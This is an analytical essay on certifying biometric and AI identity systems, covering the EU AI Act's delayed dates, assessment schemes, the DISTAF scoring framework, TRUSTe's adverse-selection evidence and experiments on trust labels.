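In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a delayed standard if the earlier consultation on the draft goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says they will then deal with comments from the consultation in the next version. The first version could therefore take effect with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

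### The new dates and the shortage of assessors

The EU gave the late standards, and delays in setting up national authorities, as its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. These are the main dates for biometric systems after the July amendment:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | the original bans, including those on some biometric uses |
| 2 August 2025 | rules for designating notified bodies |
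| 2 December 2027 | high-risk rules for biometric systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2030 | high-risk rules for older systems meant for public authorities |

Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment clarified that this exemption covers every system of the same type and model. If a vendor sells one face search system to a stadium in November 2027, it can sell identical systems to other private customers in 2032 without an assessment. This gives vendors a reason to launch products early and avoid changing them. A vendor might lose the exemption by replacing a biased network with a fairer one.

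Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but her point about time holds even for someone who wants stricter rules. The delay will help only if standards and assessors are ready by the end of 2027.

The number of notified bodies for biometrics is unclear but probably very small. A member state needs a notifying authority before it can designate notified bodies. Member states had until August 2025 to name this authority and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had named both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the law's implementation. The official list of codes for designating notified bodies became law only in July.

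Some assessors are preparing to certify biometric systems under the Act. BSI says in *Building Trust in High-Risk Biometric AI Systems* that it is accredited to assess all three high-risk biometric types. In *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, Singal (2026) reported in October that BSI had also launched an assurance scheme for high-risk biometrics. But an accredited assessor can't issue certificates under the Act until a member state designates it, and BSI doesn't say that one has.

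If the standards are still incomplete in December 2027 and no notified body has capacity, vendors will have no legal way to sell new systems to private customers.

### What an assessor does in practice

*AI Assessment in Practice* describes a Swiss assessment scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the certification company CertX. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and turned them into objectives. Each objective has one or more means of compliance, which are processes to follow, documents to write or technical methods to apply.

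| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

The applicant first rates the risk of its own system, and the certifier checks the rating. The certifier then works through the objectives in Jira, a project management tool, while a separate program runs technical tests on the model.

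Under one objective, the applicant should define metrics for the system's performance and reliability. To comply, the applicant chooses and justifies metrics for each task and states the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data. Suppose a vendor applies with a system that looks for banned fans at a stadium, and expects it to recognise 90% of them and wrongly flag 0.5% of other spectators. The assessor can check that both metrics suit the task and that the test results support the figures. With 30,000 spectators, the system would wrongly flag about 150 people at every match, but the objective sets no limit for judging whether that is too many.

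The technical tests have a similar limitation. Forster and colleagues identified 95 methods for assessing models and discuss software toolkits that search for adversarial examples. If a toolkit finds none, the network may be robust, or the search may have been too weak.

The published version of the scheme also leaves fairness for a later stage, which is a serious gap for face recognition. The scheme is still useful because it makes a vendor state its expectations before the assessor sees the results, and it keeps a record that a later assessor can follow. Forster and colleagues note that laws and standards don't clearly specify which methods and metrics to use, so any assessor has to choose them, and two assessors could choose differently.

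### Retraining and systems that keep learning

The Act deals with updates more carefully than the FIDO Alliance's policy, which leaves "significant" undefined. It defines a substantial modification as a change that the vendor did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system.

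A vendor can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in advance. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the vendor determined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The definition of a substantial change also excludes planned changes to other systems, so the exclusion should cover a vendor that retrains its network every few months and releases the new version.

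The stadium vendor could write this plan:

1. Retrain the network every three months on new pictures from the same kinds of camera.
2. Test it on a fixed set of pictures that the training never uses.
3. Release it only if it recognises at least 90% of banned fans and wrongly flags at most 0.5% of others, in every demographic group.
4. Otherwise keep the old version.

Steps 3 and 4 are precise enough for a formal specification. An engineer can prove that the release program never lets through a network that failed the test, though nobody can prove that the next network will be accurate. But the Act doesn't require such a plan to contain numbers, and a vaguer one might contain only a promise to "maintain performance".

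Even a good plan can wear out. Suppose the vendor trains five candidate networks that are all slightly too inaccurate, and each has a 20% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

or 67%. An assessor should therefore limit the number of candidates or require fresh test pictures.

The conformity assessment route also determines who judges an unplanned change. A vendor with a notified body's certificate must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. Under internal control, the vendor decides this itself.

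Customers can also change a system. If a police force moved the threshold far outside the documented range, this would probably count as a substantial modification. The force would then take on the vendor's legal duties, including the new assessment. Under the July amendment, the original vendor would have to give the force its technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The documented range could therefore work much like a limit in a certificate, unless the vendor made it wide enough to cover every setting.

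### Whether standards can carry this load

Critics object that the EU passed a vague law and left private organisations to decide what it means. In a complaint file published by the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, a complainant questions the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, report that scholars also criticise the reliance on private assessors who have contracts with the vendors they assess.

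Defenders reply that engineers need more detail than a law can provide. EVS, the Estonian standards organisation, argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and turn regulation into engineering practice. EVS has an interest in saying so, but a law could hardly explain how to photograph volunteers or calculate a confidence interval. Defenders can also argue that a fixed number would soon be out of date, which is ETSI's reason for setting no limit on missed attacks. A limit based on the face matchers of 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, might be far too lenient today.

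Standards have not moved faster than the law, which weakens the argument about obsolescence. JTC 21 took more than three years to produce its first standard in support of the Act. The Commission proposed the July amendment in November 2025, and it became law within eight months. That amendment was a postponement that industry wanted, and a dispute over error rates might well take longer. But NIST and the FIDO Alliance both publish numerical limits and revise them, so limits don't have to be permanent.

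The critics are right about the limits themselves, because how many innocent people a stadium or a police force may wrongly flag is a political question, and the people who might be flagged have little say in JTC 21. A committee of engineers is a good place to settle the technical question of how to measure a false positive rate. The Act already offers a way to separate the two decisions. If harmonised standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. It could use them to set maximum error rates for face search, measured by the methods in the standards, and lower those maximums as matchers improve without amending the Act.

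## Whether certificates make systems more trustworthy or only more trusted

Maximum error rates would give assessors something definite to check, but accuracy is only part of what makes an identity system worth trusting. A system can match faces almost perfectly and still leak its users' data or shut out people who have no passport. The Alan Turing Institute's briefing on digital identity outlined a framework for assessing trustworthiness as a whole. Horton (2021) reports in *Turing researchers tackle over-reliance on blind trust in digital IDs* that the institute planned to develop the framework in consultation with governments, humanitarian organisations and industry.

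### Six scores from 400 metrics

The result is the Digital Identity Systems Trustworthiness Assessment Framework (DISTAF). *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Electronic Identity Management Systems* (Bottarelli, Epiphaniou and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The framework's six pillars are the qualities listed in the briefing, such as security and privacy. The pillars contain more than 65 mechanisms, such as access control, and these contain more than 400 metrics from standards and technical guidelines. An assessor can score both a system's design and its operation after launch.

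The framework converts every metric to a score from 0% to 100%, with 100% for a "yes" and 0% for a "no". A mechanism's score is the weighted average of its metrics, and a pillar's score is the weighted average of its mechanisms. Weights are equal by default. It keeps the six pillar scores separate, so good privacy can't make up for bad security.

Within a pillar, however, averaging can hide a serious fault. The false reject rate (FRR) enters the calculation as 100% minus FRR. Suppose a vendor retrains its face network and the FRR rises from 2% to 10%. The system now refuses five times as many genuine users, but the metric only drops from 98% to 90%. In a mechanism with sixteen equally weighted metrics, the average falls by

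(98 − 90) / 16 = 0.5

or half a percentage point. If the pillar has ten mechanisms, its score falls by 0.05 points. Sixteen is the number of metrics for access control. The FRR belongs to another mechanism, so the exact figures would differ, but the effect would still be small. The framework's software colours any score above 66% green, so even a system that refused a third of its genuine users would get a green FRR score.

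Bottarelli and colleagues recognise the general problem and respond by making some metrics mandatory. If a system fails one, its mechanism and pillar can't score above fixed caps. In their example, a system that lacks automated password recovery but would otherwise score 95% on both levels is capped at 40% for the mechanism and 80% for the pillar. The software also colours both scores deep pink, so the failure stays visible.

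A cap on the false rejection rate (FRR) could solve the FRR problem too, but Bottarelli and colleagues don't specify one. They would need to decide which rates count as failing. A system either offers password recovery or it doesn't, but an FRR of 10% is a failure only if somebody has set the maximum below 10%. DISTAF therefore needs the same decision that the British trust framework and the AI Act leave open.

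Assessors can also declare that a system complies with a standard, and the software then fills in the related scores. Compliance with the CIS Controls, a set of cybersecurity practices, satisfies seven metrics. This saves time when there are 400 metrics, but those scores then depend on how well somebody checked compliance.

Bottarelli and colleagues tried the framework on a small identity system they built with MOSIP, an open-source identity platform. They deliberately left out advanced safeguards such as continuous threat monitoring, and the system got low scores. The trial shows that assessors can use the framework and that missing safeguards lower the scores, but not that systems with higher scores have fewer breaches or wrongful refusals. To test that, researchers would have to score several working systems and then record what went wrong in each.

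The framework is mainly meant to help designers find gaps in their own systems, and a designer can look up the FRR directly instead of relying on the average. The averages would do more harm if a vendor advertised them to customers.

### Four ways to improve a system

Certification makes systems more trustworthy only if it changes what suppliers build or which suppliers stay in business. It could do this by getting faults fixed, making suppliers prepare for certification, excluding bad suppliers, or making somebody pay for mistakes.

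The most direct way certification can make a system more trustworthy is by making the applicant fix its faults. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for the Swiss Digital Trust Label, a certification label for digital services. Auditors check a service against 35 criteria, and the applicant must fix any problems they find. The label lasts three years, with two more audits in that time. These are good rules, but they don't establish how many faults the auditors find or how serious those faults are.

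Certifiers can also overlook faults that users report. TRUSTe, an American organisation, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated and cleared a company called Gratis Internet. A lawsuit by New York's Attorney General later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

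Suppliers may also improve their systems before an assessor arrives. This effect could be large, but it is hard to measure because it happens before the first test. GDS, for instance, paid for security work on One Login while the service was off the register, but it might have done the work anyway. The improvement can also be narrow if suppliers train their systems only for the attacks they expect in the test.

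Exclusion works only if certifiers refuse or withdraw certificates when they should. TRUSTe revoked two certificates in its first ten years. Withdrawals also have to reflect real faults, but One Login lost its certificate with no reported change in its face check.

The last possibility is liability, since a certifier that had to compensate users for a careless decision would have a strong reason to check thoroughly. But TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and its competitor BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman points out that certifiers had an incentive to be lenient, because they earned a fee for each site they approved and nothing for those they rejected. He suggests holding certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. They would then probably charge more and certify fewer companies.

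Testing laboratories could provide much better evidence on the first two effects. They know which products failed at first and what the vendor changed before trying again. If they published this information without naming the vendors, outsiders could see how often testing leads to a better product. A list of passes can't show this, because it doesn't distinguish products that were always good from those repaired with a laboratory's help.

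### The web seals that bad sites wanted

Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He examined about half a million of the most visited websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, then scanned for spyware.

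| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe had certified 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) and 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy sites (0.38%). A visitor who understood this would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

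Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people it should keep out. A dubious site has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and it could easily get a seal because TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. Visitors might eventually learn to ignore the seal, but Edelman argues that the business can survive as long as enough of them learn slowly or not at all.

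The membership lists fit this account. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had no measurements from the earlier years, so he judged all the lists by how the sites behaved later. A site that behaved badly in 2000 and then reformed would count as trustworthy throughout.

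The 2006 figure also suggests that the gap was smaller across TRUSTe's whole membership than among its most visited sites, 5.4% of which were untrustworthy. But the gap among popular sites doesn't seem to come from differences in traffic or type of site, because it remained when Edelman controlled for both. It also remained when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

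The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is much weaker. If its members had been as risky as other sites, about seven of the 287 would have been untrustworthy, and three or fewer would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Edelman writes that the advantage holds for complex sites too, but his table for those sites shows a disadvantage, which could also be due to chance. BBBOnLine did check applicants more carefully, which caused delays. It reported only 631 certificates in all and later closed the programme to new applicants.

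TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. This is fair, since TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer advertising software. Edelman had already argued that visitors take a seal as a sign of general good conduct, so they care about these outcomes. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe added that one of the four sites he had criticised by name was on its list by mistake and had never held a certificate. Removing that site from the count would lower the share only from 5.4% to 5.3%. TRUSTe also conceded that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

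A more basic limitation is that Edelman compared sites with and without seals, not the same sites before and after certification. Suppose 8% of applicants were untrustworthy when they applied, and TRUSTe's rules reduced this to 5.4%. Certification would then have reformed about a third of the bad sites, but certified sites would still have been twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. His results are strong evidence that the seal was a bad guide for visitors, but they don't show whether certification improved the sites.

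The findings don't transfer directly to face checks. For a FIDO certificate, a laboratory tests the product on volunteers and with masks, so a vendor can't get one just by describing its own practices. A very bad product would probably fail. British companies also need a certificate to offer digital right-to-work checks, so both good and bad providers have to apply. Adverse selection is a greater risk where certification is voluntary and vendors set their own targets. If the harmonised standards set no error limits, declaring its own compliance under the AI Act could also be almost as easy for a vendor as getting a TRUSTe seal.

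### Labels in experiments

Edelman measured how trustworthy the sites were. Most research on labels for AI systems measures how much people trust them.

Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the census by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated them again, assuming the AI had received the label.

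| Average rating | Without label | With label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 | 4.6 |

The increases are modest. Participants still trusted a labelled system for high-stakes decisions less than an unlabelled one for low-stakes decisions. The design may also exaggerate the effect, because there was no control group and participants answered the same question again just after reading about the label, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers expected. The foundation behind the label paid part of the survey's costs, though Scharowski and colleagues say it had no role in the research.

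They also interviewed 12 people about the label's four categories. Eleven understood "security" roughly as the label defines it, nine understood "data protection" and eight "reliability". Only two correctly understood "fair user interaction", which covers equal treatment of users and a ban on price discrimination based on their data. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but it shows that a label can reassure people about something it doesn't cover.

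The label also does not show how accurate an AI system is, and some interviewees warned that it could therefore encourage "blind trust". Scharowski and colleagues recommend adding performance figures to such labels or publishing them alongside.

Later experiments differ on how much labels affect trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which labels increased both trust and the intention to use AI. The first compared people who saw a label with others who didn't, which avoids the problem of asking the same person twice, but its 128 participants were a convenience sample recruited largely through social media. Labels that listed the principles behind them had a stronger effect than plain ones. But *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals generally didn't change trust and raised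 it only among participants who trusted the institution that issued them.

Who issues a label may explain part of the disagreement. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. But *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed views on self-certification from interviews about prototype labels.

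In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants wanted verification most but understood seals for it least. A formal proof about a face network could therefore impress customers who don't know that it covers only tiny changes to the pixels.

The clearest evidence that a label alone can affect trust comes from *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026). Pfeuffer showed 100 people smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness from low to high. Participants trusted products with better labels more, were more willing to use them and thought them worth more money. The products didn't exist, so their real quality couldn't have influenced the answers. Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with an intermediate one.

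That last result matters for certificates that a product either has or lacks. Customers may give an uncertified face check the benefit of the doubt even if it failed its test, because they can't tell a failed product from one that nobody has assessed. However, de Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled system lowered people's trust in unlabelled ones, which would put commercial pressure on vendors to get a label. Vendors would improve their products in response only if the label was hard to get otherwise. A label with several levels could give them a reason to go beyond the minimum, provided that customers paid more for the higher levels.

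### What happens after people use the system

Experience with a system can correct trust that its certificate has raised too far. The vendor OwnYourAI's summary *Certified But Imperfect* describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, participants with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (an average of 3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, trust and vigilance depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. Users of a certified system that performed badly were more disappointed than users of an equally bad uncertified one, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

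Certification also had a benefit, because people with an unreliable system were more likely to follow its correct advice if they believed it was certified. So the certificate didn't simply make people gullible, but their lower vigilance at the start is a concern for any system whose first decision matters a great deal.

Face checks give their users much less chance to learn from experience. A woman who opens a bank account finds out at once if the system wrongly refuses her. If another bank's system accepts an impostor in her name, she may hear nothing until a debt collector writes to her. She therefore learns something from experience about the false reject rate but almost nothing about the false accept rate. To judge security, customers depend on the certificate for far longer than the participants in the experiment did.

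### Britain's trust mark

The British government wants both trustworthy identity services and a public that trusts them. To learn what would earn that trust, it commissioned discussions with 96 people between April and June 2023. DSIT's *Public dialogue on trust in digital identity services* (2024) reports the findings. Participants spent about 20 hours on the subject, heard from specialists and watched interviews with people who had struggled to prove their identity, including an asylum seeker and a prison leaver. The group was diverse but not statistically representative. The organisers assumed that Britain would develop digital identity services and asked what rules those services should follow.

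Participants wanted to know who is responsible when something goes wrong and what users can do about it. They asked for a rigorous complaints procedure, control over their data, and services that work for people with disabilities or no fixed address. Convenience alone did not persuade them. Many of these demands concern what happens after a mistake, which laboratory tests of a face matcher don't cover. Participants' trust in government, which was generally low at the time, also affected how they judged identity services. This fits the finding by Wischnewski and colleagues that a seal helps only if people trust its issuer.

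The government has since designed a mark called UK CertifID for services on its official register. *UK CertifID* (2026), a post on a government blog, explains that the mark is optional and that only services certified against version 1.0 or later of the trust framework can use it. The mark comes with a unique number so users can check whether it is genuine. In March 2026 the mark was not yet in use.

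The government tested several options for the mark's name and design on a nationally representative group of 151 people. It wanted a mark that was clear, trustworthy and memorable, and it chose the option that did best. That is enough people to identify a clear favourite, though a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The test measured people's reactions to the branding, so it couldn't show whether services with the mark are secure. The blog post doesn't mention any test of whether people understood what the mark certifies.

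The government hopes the mark will give people more confidence that a service is "safe, secure and is backed by government standards". Those standards set no maximum error rates for face checks, but many users would probably assume they do. The government could test this by showing people the mark and asking what they think it guarantees. If most believed that it limited how often a service could accept the wrong face, the government would have to explain the mark better or introduce such a limit.
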